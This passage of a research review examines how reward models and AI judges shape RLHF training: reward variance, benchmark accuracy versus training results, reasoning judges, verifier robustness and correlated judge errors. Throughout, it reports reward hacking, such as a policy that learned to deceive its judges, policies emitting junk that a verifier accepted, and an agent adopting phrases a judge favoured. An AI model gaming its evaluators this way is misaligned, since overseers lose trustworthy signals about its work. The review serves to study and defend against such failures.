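| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

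The training algorithm was RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. With two answers per prompt, as here, the update is proportional to the difference between their scores.

Training on the flattened gold reward raised the true gold reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models did. After one epoch, which covered half of the prompts, the gain in gold reward correlated with reward variance at 0.834 and with on-policy accuracy at −0.283. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.940.

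I would not read too much into the negative sign.

The correlations cover only six reward models, and among the five trained ones, the order by variance is the same as the order by on-policy accuracy. The negative correlation therefore comes from the flattened reward, which the researchers designed to be accurate but to train a policy slowly. Four repeats with a 1-billion-parameter policy gave weaker correlations for variance, between 0.26 and 0.41, and in one repeat on-policy accuracy was the better predictor. The combined measure had a correlation of 0.73 or more in three repeats and 0.29 in the other. The evidence that variance matters alongside accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that variance matters more than accuracy.

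Training on the unmodified gold reward is a less artificial test. In the first couple of epochs, training on a reward model raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. This may be because less of the gold reward's variance comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. Razin and colleagues rescaled every reward to have a standard deviation of 1 across 5,000 answers to 500 prompts, so the variances in the table are roughly the share of total variance that lies between answers to the same prompt. For the gold reward, that share is about a quarter. The rest comes from some prompts getting higher scores than others, and RLOO subtracts out those differences between prompts. Reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, which may be why their share is larger.

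The advantage didn't last. As training continued, the gold reward leveled off sooner under the trained reward models, and in some cases fell as the policy began to exploit their errors.

To test whether the best evaluator depends on the policy, Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models. For a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the best reward model scored 74.5 on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test. It raised the gold reward by 0.320, compared with 0.278 for a reward model that scored 90.9. For the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, the reward model that scored 90.9 was best. The least accurate of the four had the highest reward variance for every policy and always produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but never the largest gain in gold reward. Higher variance makes the policy change faster, but whether those changes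 are useful depends on the reward model's accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also found that the best choice depends on the policy, since results could get much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

### Where the effect weakens

This problem disappears in best-of-n selection. Only the order of the scores matters there, so a perfectly accurate evaluator always picks the best answer available, however small the gaps between scores. Evaluator A in the example above would therefore be the better choice. When selection is partly random, however, the best reward to use can differ slightly from the true one. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds this in a simple mathematical model of sampling guided by a judge, where the difference grows as the randomness increases.

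If an evaluator shrinks all its scores on one prompt by the same factor, GRPO's rescaling cancels that factor. *SCOPE* (2026) points out that the squares of the rescaled scores in a group of G answers always add up to G, however close together the raw scores are. Under GRPO, the flattened gold reward should therefore train a policy about as fast as the original, provided that the rescaling applies only to the evaluator's scores and not to a KL penalty mixed in with them.

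Razin and colleagues ran GRPO only with the four public reward models, not with the flattened reward, so they didn't test this prediction. The most effective reward model still varied between policies, though for the two Llama policies the differences were mostly within the noise. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the reward model with the lowest variance gave the largest gain in gold reward, 0.131, while the one with the highest variance gave 0.080. The highest-variance model again produced the largest proxy gains for all three policies, but it was also the least accurate, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of variance on gold reward.

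Rescaling can't fully make up for low reward variance that comes from rare outputs. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes questions with one correct answer and a reward of 1 or 0. Under its assumptions, the plain gradient is at most proportional to the reward variance. GRPO divides that gradient by the reward's standard deviation, so its gradient is at most proportional to the standard deviation. If the policy's chance of a correct answer drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the limit on the plain gradient falls by a factor of 99 and the limit on GRPO's by a factor of 10. Groups are also small in practice. With a success rate of 1 percent and eight answers per group, 92 percent of groups contain no correct answer, and the policy learns nothing from them.

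But rescaling enlarges meaningless differences as well as real ones. If a judge's scores for eight equally good answers differ only by noise, GRPO scales that noise up to the size of a real signal. In Ge and colleagues' experiments on math problems, rescaling for each prompt helped a policy with 1.5 billion parameters but made no clear difference for one with 7 billion.

The finding also depends on measuring progress by training time. Razin and colleagues ran six epochs in the main experiment and two in the experiment with public reward models, and they note that developers commonly stop RLHF after a few epochs to avoid reward hacking. Accuracy is much more useful if the limit is a KL budget instead, because policies trained with the perfectly accurate reward had moved much less from their starting point at the same level of gold reward. A developer who can train for longer may therefore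 prefer the more accurate reward, even though it trains the policy more slowly.

### The accuracy paradox

An earlier experiment suggested that the most accurate reward model isn't always the best. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They used PPO and stopped any run that moved too far from the starting policy. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers trained these reward models for between 2 and 5,730 steps, which produced accuracies of 49 to 69 percent for relevance, 64 to 77 percent for factuality and 44 to 70 percent for completeness.

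Moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies on all three tasks and at all three policy sizes. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to overfitting by the most accurate reward models.

Reward variance explains only part of the pattern. With the smallest policy, the best teacher's rewards for relevance and completeness varied more than the most accurate model's, but its rewards for factuality varied less. Chen and colleagues also measured how much rewards varied over training, a measure that mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Razin and colleagues' theorem concerns only differences between answers to the same prompt.

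The evidence for the paradox itself is also limited. The reward models that graded the final policies had accuracies of 69.6, 77.8 and 70.9 percent, barely above the best ones used for training, so the grades contained many errors. The listed settings give a single random seed. When researchers compare many reward models and pick the best from noisy results, their choice will often have mid-range accuracy because most of the candidates do. The experiment is suggestive, but Razin and colleagues' runs are better evidence because they have three repeats each and a stated mechanism.

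### When the spread collapses later

High reward variance at the start doesn't ensure fast progress either. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study policies that get stuck on mediocre answers. In their simulations, the best answer earns a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all the others −1. If a policy writes the best answer 1 percent of the time, the mediocre one 93 percent and bad ones 6 percent, the formula given earlier yields a push of 0.099 for the mediocre answer and only 0.003 for the best. The policy then writes the mediocre answer more and more often, until nearly all its answers are the same and the reward variance is close to zero.

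If the evaluator wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the best answer's push rises to 0.020, the mediocre answer's becomes negative, and the policy moves directly toward the best answer. Yet the starting variance is lower with the error (0.04) than without it (0.18), so choosing the evaluator with the higher starting variance would select the worse teacher.

Shang and colleagues prove that if the best answer's starting probability is p, training on the true reward takes time of at least order p^(−14/13), while training on the mistaken reward takes at most order 1/p. These exponents are close, so the proof guarantees a large difference only when p is very small. The result also assumes that making either the mediocre answer or the best one more likely doesn't directly help the other. If the two answers are similar, learning the mediocre one can help the policy learn the best one.

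A similar effect appeared in a real model. Qwen3-1.7B was trained with GRPO to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction, and the other gave one point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the half-point reward could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Partial credit gives more information about each answer, but it can also reward a mediocre answer enough that the policy stops looking for a better one.

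### Getting the spread back

Multiplying all the scores by a larger constant increases their variance, but it also increases the noise in the estimated gradient. Razin and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments and saw no change in the trends. They suggest training reward models to leave larger margins between good and bad answers, but did not test this.

A more thorough judge can reduce the spread of scores as a side effect. Many judges score an answer on several criteria and average the results. If four criteria vary equally and each pair has a correlation of 0.2, their average has only 40 percent of the variance of a single criterion. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) identifies this loss of variance as a drawback of combining criteria into one score. However, averaging also cancels some of the judge's errors, so the signal may be cleaner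 even though the spread is smaller.

Another option is to change the prompts instead of the evaluator. Developers already filter out math problems that the policy always or never solves, because every answer to such a problem gets the same reward. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) extends this idea to tasks without answer keys by adapting prompts to the policy so that the judge's scores for the policy's answers differ more.

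## Does a judge that does better on tests train a better policy?

Developers usually choose an evaluator by its score on a test set, because training a policy with every candidate and comparing the results takes far more compute. On average, evaluators with higher test scores train better policies. But two evaluators with the same score can train very different policies, and in several experiments the evaluator with the lower score trained the better policy.

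### What a benchmark score predicts

In one simple case, a test score would be all a developer needs. Suppose, as in the earlier best-of-n calculation, that the evaluator's errors are normally distributed and independent of the gold reward. Its accuracy on random pairs of answers then depends only on ρ, the correlation between its score and the gold reward:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

An accuracy of 80 percent corresponds to a ρ of 0.81, and 90 percent to 0.95. The gain from best-of-n selection is proportional to ρ, so the more accurate evaluator would always produce a larger gain, by a predictable margin.

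In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) checked how far real reward models depart from this. They fine-tuned ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies. For every pairing, they compared how much the gold reward rose when they optimized the proxy with how much it rose when they optimized the gold reward directly.

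The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO. So accuracy helps predict the result, but it doesn't reliably identify the best proxy. Under PPO, the most accurate proxy did about as well as if its policy had always ranked second out of nine. Proxies with similar accuracy also differed in how much overoptimization they caused. With one reward model as the gold standard, the gold reward hardly fell under heavy selection, and with another it fell for nearly every proxy. These reward models differed only in how many random label errors they learned from. That should make them easier to compare by test score than public reward models, which also differ in size, data and starting model.

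One possible response to Razin and colleagues' warning about static accuracy is to test evaluators on answers from the model they will train. When Wen and colleagues tried this, the correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the test answers mattered more than which model wrote them. For PPO, the most informative pairs compared a very good answer with a middling one, while for best-of-n they compared a middling answer with a poor one. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO pushing the policy further, so that the evaluator spends more of the run comparing good answers. A test built from the untrained policy's answers contains few good ones.

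Malik and colleagues found a wider gap between selection and training. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to a range of questions, and the models' scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the picks. They then trained policies with 17 of the reward models, using PPO. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark trained about equally good policies, except for those poorly matched to the policy or its prompts. They note that Ivison and colleagues similarly reported in 2024 that reward models with different benchmark accuracies gave similar results in PPO.

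An optimization-limited run would produce a plateau like this, because the policy would improve too little for differences between the reward models to show. The plateau could also come from how the results were reported. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, over several training settings, which hides any damage that a weaker reward model does later in training.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used people's votes to compare the trained policies. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine public reward models scored them. For each reward model, the researchers paired its top-scoring answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen alternative and trained a copy of the Llama model on these pairs. They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote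 between the answers of two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

The original Llama model had a rating of 1178. The best policy reached 1216, so it would beat the original about 55 percent of the time. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, trained the lowest-rated policy, at 1172. That is within the margin of error of the original, so there was no measurable improvement. In the InternLM2 series, the reward model with 20 billion parameters was better than the one with 7 billion at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with 63 percent accuracy against 60, but it trained a lower-rated policy, at 1173 against 1204.

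Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on pairs that people had already voted on predicted the ratings best of the measures they tried, with a correlation of about 0.77. For most measures, a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average score did, which makes sense if a policy can exploit any weak spot. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

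I would not conclude from this that RewardBench scores are worse than useless. The researchers had picked reward models that scored well on it, and scores often predict performance poorly within a group already selected for high scores. With only nine reward models and dozens of possible predictors, the highest correlation probably overstates how well that predictor works. The Llama model also generated all its answers before training began, so it could not search for a reward model's errors as it learned.

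### Story judges that reason and story judges that don't

Raychev and colleagues trained policies with judges to test whether those that write out their reasoning produce better policies than those that answer immediately. They credit earlier work, including a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, with showing that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set can be a poor predictor of training results.

Their gold judge, which gives verdicts without reasoning, agreed with Reddit votes on 79 percent of held-out story pairs. The researchers used its labels for about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories to train the smaller Qwen3 judges. The answer-only judges learned to imitate these labels, while GRPO rewarded the reasoning judges for reaching the same verdicts. At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on more held-out pairs than the answer-only judge did. Training raised the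 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement from 60 to 83 percent.

Each judge then trained policies to write stories. At every step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts conflicted, the trainer dropped the pair. The runs lasted about 460 steps. The gold judge compared snapshots of all the policies to produce Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the time.

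The answer-only judge produced the higher peak in seven of the eight matched settings.

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only peak minus reasoning peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
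| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average gap is 126 points, or a win rate of about 67 percent. Only five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals come from resampling the gold judge's comparisons, so they don't account for variation between training runs, and each setting had only one run per judge.

The policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further after their peaks, losing 130 points on average by the end, compared with 60 for the others. For example, between steps 320 and 460, one 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose by 163 points while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. At step 460, a policy trained by the same judge model without any fine-tuning had a gold rating of 542. At step 450, however, the fine-tuned judge's policy was ahead, 577 to 414, so the two are best treated as level. Fine-tuning had made the judge much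 more accurate and given its policy a much higher peak, but the policy had lost its advantage by the end of the run.

Raychev and colleagues also trained policies with earlier versions of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, saved every 50 steps. The judge's accuracy rose steadily from 59.7 percent to 82.3 percent, but the version saved at step 250, with an accuracy of 79.2 percent, trained a better policy than the final version. This is weak evidence on its own because there was only one short run per version, but it fits the rest of the results.

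Part of the explanation may be that accuracy gives every pair the same weight, whereas training doesn't. In DPO, let Δ measure how much the policy has raised the log-probability of the better story relative to the worse one, compared with the reference model. With σ as the logistic function, the loss is −log σ(βΔ) if the judge picks the better story and −log σ(−βΔ) if it picks the worse one. The gradients of the two losses differ by exactly

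β × (gradient of Δ).

A wrong verdict therefore does more damage on a pair that can change the policy a lot. Two judges can make the same number of mistakes and still push the policy in different directions. They can also drop different pairs for contradictory verdicts. Either effect could create a gap between test scores and training results, but Raychev and colleagues didn't measure them, so we don't know why the reasoning judges did worse.

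### Bigger judges, and how far to trust the ratings

Judge size was a better guide than judge format. These were the six best combinations under the gold judge:

| Policy size | Judge | Average of best five snapshots (Elo) | Peak (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4B answer-only | 1645 | 1736 |
| 4B | 14B answer-only | 1630 | 1719 |
| 4B | 8B answer-only | 1513 | 1549 |
| 4B | 8B reasoning | 1488 | 1507 |
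| 4B | 4B answer-only | 1467 | 1488 |
| 4B | 14B reasoning | 1437 | 1451 |

With a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak score by 231 points, enough to win about 79 percent of comparisons. So enlarging a judge can be worthwhile even when it is already bigger than the policy. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one.

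The policies in these runs had not improved as much as their judges allowed either. In a separate set of runs with an answer-only judge, Raychev and colleagues varied β, which controls how strongly DPO keeps the policy close to its reference model. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from about 380 to 1122, though the peak did not rise at every step. A better judge and more optimization both helped, so the setup was in neither of the two pure regimes.

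The answer-only judges' win is less certain, for reasons Raychev and colleagues give. The two kinds of judge learned by different methods, so the format may not be what mattered. The gold judge is also an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family. On unfamiliar stories, fine-tuned judges might fall back on the preferences of the models they started as, so the answer-only judges could agree with the gold judge because of a shared bias, regardless of how good the stories are.

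A small check with a different judge makes this worry more serious. Raychev and colleagues took the peak snapshots for two of the settings, both with 4-billion-parameter policies, and asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to compare their stories. Policies trained by answer-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons. The researchers call this inconclusive, and the 95 percent interval, 42 to 63 percent, does leave open which format is better. But if the gold ratings had carried over, the answer-only side should have won about 69 percent of the comparisons in one setting and 83 percent in the other, and it won only 43 and 63 percent. Some drop was likely because the new judge used a different scoring guide and gave only one verdict per pair, but the gold judge's margins probably overstate the real difference.

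### Judges that copy a reasoning gold judge

Liu and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, reasons before scoring an answer from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, some directly and some after reasoning, then used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on general requests. The runs used GRPO and lasted up to 1,200 steps, far longer than the story-writing runs.

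With every judge that scored directly, the policy's score from its own judge climbed, in most runs to the maximum of 9, while its gold score rose and then dropped. Larger judges delayed the drop and generally raised the peak, much as larger reward models had done for Gao and colleagues. But even with the 14-billion-parameter judge, the policy was severely reward hacking by the end, and adding a KL penalty didn't help.

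With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising along with the judge's own score. With a reasoning judge of 1.7 billion parameters, the gold score still fell, but less sharply. The rising scores don't show that the problem was solved, because one of the highest gold scores went to the policy described earlier, which had learned to deceive both the gold judge and the judge that trained it.

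Gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped, which looks more like a policy finding a trick than one gradually learning to write well. The trick also worked outside the experiment, on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as its judge. This 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6 percent there, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2.

Liu and colleagues then varied how the judges learned. The table puts those variations in order of agreement with the gold judge.

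| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score of the policies it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B direct, with scoring guides from the gold judge | 89.72 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B reasoning, copied long reasoning | 89.34 | High at the end |
| 14B direct | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B reasoning, copied medium-length reasoning | 85.99 | In between |
| 8B reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Failed to reach a high level |
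| 4B reasoning, copied long reasoning | 85.94 | High at the end |
| 4B reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | Failed to reach a high level |
| 8B reasoning, copied short reasoning | 79.88 | Worse than with medium-length reasoning |

Agreement barely predicts the last column. Policies hacked even the judge with the highest agreement, which had the gold judge's scoring guides. Two reasoning judges had almost identical agreement, 85.94 and 85.99, but only one trained policies with high gold scores.

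The successful judges were all trained extensively on the gold judge's written reasoning, while those that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone were trained only on its scores. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning is valuable, and they may be right. But a judge that learns to imitate another model's reasoning may also learn its mistakes, and then an output that fools the imitator will often fool the original. The high gold scores could therefore come partly from shared errors. The policy that learned to deceive the gold judge clearly did not get its high scores by giving better answers.

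### Reconciling the two experiments

The experiments by Raychev and colleagues seem to contradict those by Liu and colleagues on the main question. They used different tasks, optimizers and lengths of run, and any of these could explain the contradiction. The difference between pairwise verdicts and single scores probably doesn't explain it, because Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison with pairwise judges and got the same result. The reasoning judge was more accurate there too, at 94.8 percent compared with 90.0.

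The two experiments contradict each other less once the reasoning judges' training is taken into account. In the story-writing experiment, the gold judge didn't write out any reasoning for them to copy, so they learned from its verdicts by reinforcement learning. The closest equivalents in Liu and colleagues' experiment are the judges trained by reinforcement learning alone, and these also led to reward hacking. So neither experiment gives much support for using reasoning judges trained only on verdicts.

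In each experiment, the winning judges worked the way that experiment's gold judge did, which may explain the remaining disagreement. Answer-only judges won under an answer-only gold judge, and judges with long copied reasoning won under a gold judge that reasons at length. These are only two cases, and nobody has tested this explanation. One test would be to regrade the stories with a gold judge that reasons, and Liu and colleagues' outputs with one that doesn't. If the rankings reversed, the gold scores would have been measuring the resemblance between judges more than the quality of the writing.

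In both experiments, reasoning judges did better on static tests but didn't reliably produce better policies. Larger judges also usually raised the peak gold score in both, at least among judges that answered directly. In both, a policy's score from its own judge could keep rising long after its gold score had begun to fall.

Because a gold score can be fooled, the claim that a stronger judge worked needs a different kind of check. A simple count revealed the repeated opening line in Raychev and colleagues' stories, and Liu and colleagues found the deception by reading 100 outputs. Adding another AI judge is less reassuring, since GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both gave high scores to the same kind of deceptive output.

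### Checking answers against a key

Math problems with known answers allow a stronger check. They also make the evaluator's job easier, since it only has to decide whether the policy's final answer matches the key. Even so, a program that compares answers by fixed rules may treat "180 minutes" and "3 hours" as different.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that such programs almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 14 percent of correct ones on average. The problem grew as policies became more capable, because they solved harder problems whose answers are more complicated to write down. The researchers therefore had a small language model recheck every answer the rules rejected.

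A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy trained with GRPO averaged 55.0 on six math benchmarks when the rules alone graded its answers during training. It averaged 57.3 when an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model added a second check. Further training with the rules alone did not close the gap. The evaluator was clearly limiting this run, and a better evaluator trained a better policy.

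Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognized 62 percent of the correct ones, up from 49 percent, and 73 percent of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68 percent. A developer choosing by this test would have switched to the fine-tuned verifier, but the best policy trained with it reached only 55.6, barely better than with the rules alone.

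The training curves show why. The reward jumped after about 450 steps. GPT-4o graded samples against the answer key at each checkpoint, and the share it marked correct later fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single symbol or a long run of gibberish, which the fine-tuned verifier accepted as a correct answer. Fine-tuning may not be the whole cause, since the fine-tuned verifier also received the original question in its prompt and the off-the-shelf one apparently did not.

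The researchers tested various verifiers for weaknesses by giving them 13 kinds of junk answer. One kind opened by asserting that the answer was correct. The small model accepted 22 percent of these before fine-tuning and 35 percent afterwards. Larger models were generally harder to fool, but a math-specialized model with 72 billion parameters still accepted 12 percent of the junk answers on average.

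The verifier that was hardest to fool was xVerify-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters and judges answers without reasoning first. It accepted at most about 1 percent of any of the six main kinds of junk answers. Another verifier, which reasons first, had done better on the ordinary test. It recognized 86 percent of the correct answers, compared with 78 percent for xVerify, and both were right 90 percent of the time when they accepted an answer. But the reasoning verifier accepted more than a quarter of one kind of junk. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grading throughout, and the policy didn't collapse.

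Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers that give direct verdicts, because a policy can steer a written chain of reasoning. That doesn't mean all evaluators should skip reasoning, since direct verdicts didn't protect the judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Those judges had no answer key and had to assess whole responses, which gives a policy much more to exploit than comparing an answer with a key does.

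A junk-answer test is easy to run, and it would have revealed the fine-tuned verifier's weakness before training began. But it doesn't precisely predict whether a policy will exploit a verifier. The off-the-shelf model accepted 24 percent of answers that were just an empty symbol, yet the policy it trained never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. If they are right, a training run without reward hacking shows only that this policy didn't find a flaw, and a more capable policy might find one in the same verifier.

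### Improving the test score directly

Revising a judge's instructions may not raise its test score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code from 54 software directories on a scale of 1 to 5. With the original instructions, its ratings exactly matched the reference scores for 25 directories. Four revisions introduced tighter definitions, limits on the scores for particular defects, and an added reasoning step, and the number of matches after each was 24, 25, 24 and 23.

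The next change kept the scoring criteria the same but had the judge write its explanation before its score instead of after, which produced 28 matches. Wahi concludes that constraining how a judge answers works better than telling it what to value. That may be right, but the conclusion rests on a difference of five directories, and a model supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores. Nobody trained a policy with any of these judges, so the extra matches may not have helped in training.

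Test scores were also easy to inflate. One set of instructions matched 80 percent of the reference scores on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 52 percent on the full set. In another of Wahi's systems, an optimizer rewrote the instructions of an AI agent that reviewed documents, to raise the marks that a judge gave the agent's explanations. The pass rate rose from 23 to 80 percent because the agent had started using phrases that the judge scored highly, but the agent was no better at finding problems in the documents.

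In an early version of the code-rating system, a model rewrote the judge's instructions. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained any ratings, so the software filled in a 3 every time. Because a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system picked this version as the best judge so far, and only a human review caught the mistake.

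## Why do strong and weak judges accept the same wrong answers?

A judge without an answer key must either solve the problem itself or rely on whether the answer looks right, for example whether each step follows and the result is a sensible size. Zhou argues that a judge relying on appearance measures plausibility instead of correctness. Right answers usually look right, so the judge can still do well on a test set. But once its verdicts are used as the reward, a policy that can't solve a problem can get the same reward for a wrong answer that looks right. The sum that a 7-billion-parameter judge wrongly accepted in Wang's experiment was an answer of this kind, with every step correct except the last. A larger judge reads the same text and relies on many of the same signs, so it often accepts the answer too.

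### How far the pass rate can drift from accuracy

After two rounds of training, Zhou's self-judging math model accepted 94 percent of its own answers, although only about 20 percent were correct. The 4-billion-parameter model had to answer without reasoning. In each round, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, and DPO trained it on its own verdicts. Both percentages are averages over three runs on 1,319 questions outside the training set.

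The gap between pass rate and accuracy depends on the judge's two kinds of error. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate, and r the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge passes a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f of all answers. Subtracting a gives

gap = (1 − a)f − ar.

Since f can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a, the policy's error rate.

In Zhou's run with an 8-billion-parameter model, a was 0.331 and f was 0.930 after training, so accepted wrong answers made up 0.669 × 0.930 = 0.622 of the policy's answers. The judge rejected almost no correct answers, so the gap was nearly the same, at 0.951 − 0.331 = 0.620. Zhou calculates the ceiling from the accuracy before training, as 1 − 0.320 = 0.680, so the gap reached about nine-tenths of its ceiling.

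| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, math without reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| 8B, math without reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| 4B, math with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| 4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

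The ceiling is mostly a matter of arithmetic, although Zhou calls it a falsifiable prediction. No judge can pass more than 100 percent of answers, so the gap could exceed the ceiling only if training made the policy less accurate. The experiments are informative because they show how close the gap gets to the ceiling.

In the third row, the judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but this did little damage because the policy made few mistakes. The same weakness can be ruinous with a policy that is often wrong. A benchmark can look hard even when the policy gets most of it right. On difficult competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter model was right 64 percent of the time when it could reason, and the gap before any training was only 0.086.

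The judge's starting error rate also matters. A Llama model that judged its own answers initially accepted 13 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 65 percent for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and its pass rate drifted less. Not every exposed policy learns to exploit the weakness. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the gap grew from 0.41 to between 0.56 and 0.63 in three runs and did not grow in the other two.

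### Showing the answers to other judges

Zhou then gave the 4-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers to judges that were not used in its training. The panel in the last row accepts an answer only if the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges all accept it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the judge used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
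| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of three | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Although the 14-billion-parameter judge is more than three times the policy's size, it accepted 77 percent of the wrong answers after training. The panel did little better than the Llama judge alone. These figures come from the mildest of three runs, and the panel's average after training was 65 percent.

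If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted 24 percent of wrong answers before training and 47 percent after it. It actually accepted 44 and 55 percent, so the judges already shared many errors before training. Training then raised each judge's error rate, so the panel caught fewer wrong answers.

When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three judges on the panel accepted, the share of wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41 to 73 percent. The share of wrong answers accepted by a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel also rose, from 56 to 85 percent. The accuracy of the answers didn't change.

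### The argument against voting

Zhou gives a general argument that voting can't fix this. Suppose every judge responds to one shared signal s, which is how plausible a wrong answer looks. Judge i accepts with probability qᵢ(s), which never falls as s rises, and at any given s the judges decide independently. A panel that requires unanimity then accepts with probability

q₁(s) × q₂(s) × … × qₙ(s).

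This product also never falls as s rises, and it approaches 1 when all the individual probabilities do. Three judges who each accept a clumsy wrong answer half the time will all accept it 12.5 percent of the time, but if each accepts a polished one 95 percent of the time, all three will accept it 86 percent of the time. The same reasoning applies to majority votes and every other *monotone* rule, meaning any rule where an extra vote to accept can't turn an acceptance into a rejection.

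This conclusion follows largely from its assumptions, because if every judge accepts an answer almost every time, any sensible vote will accept it too. The argument doesn't prove that a policy can find such answers, or that a panel is no better than one judge. A unanimous panel can never accept more wrong answers than its strictest member. The argument depends on whether the judges share a single signal. If they had separate weaknesses, a policy would have to exploit all of them at once. The Llama judge's error rate rose by only 9 points, compared with 26 for the judge used in training, so the signal seems to be partly shared.

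Zhou's argument doesn't cover rules that penalize disagreement between judges, because those rules are not monotone. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a related limit that does cover them. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, their scores are the same as if the answer were better by that amount and the judges had no shared error. No calculation on the scores alone can tell these cases apart, so detecting a shared error requires an outside check.

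Afrin and Shihab also use a standard formula for how much independent information a panel contains. If J judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the error as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. With ρ at 0.4, nine judges are worth 2.1 independent ones, and no number of judges can be worth more than 2.5.

### How alike are models' mistakes?

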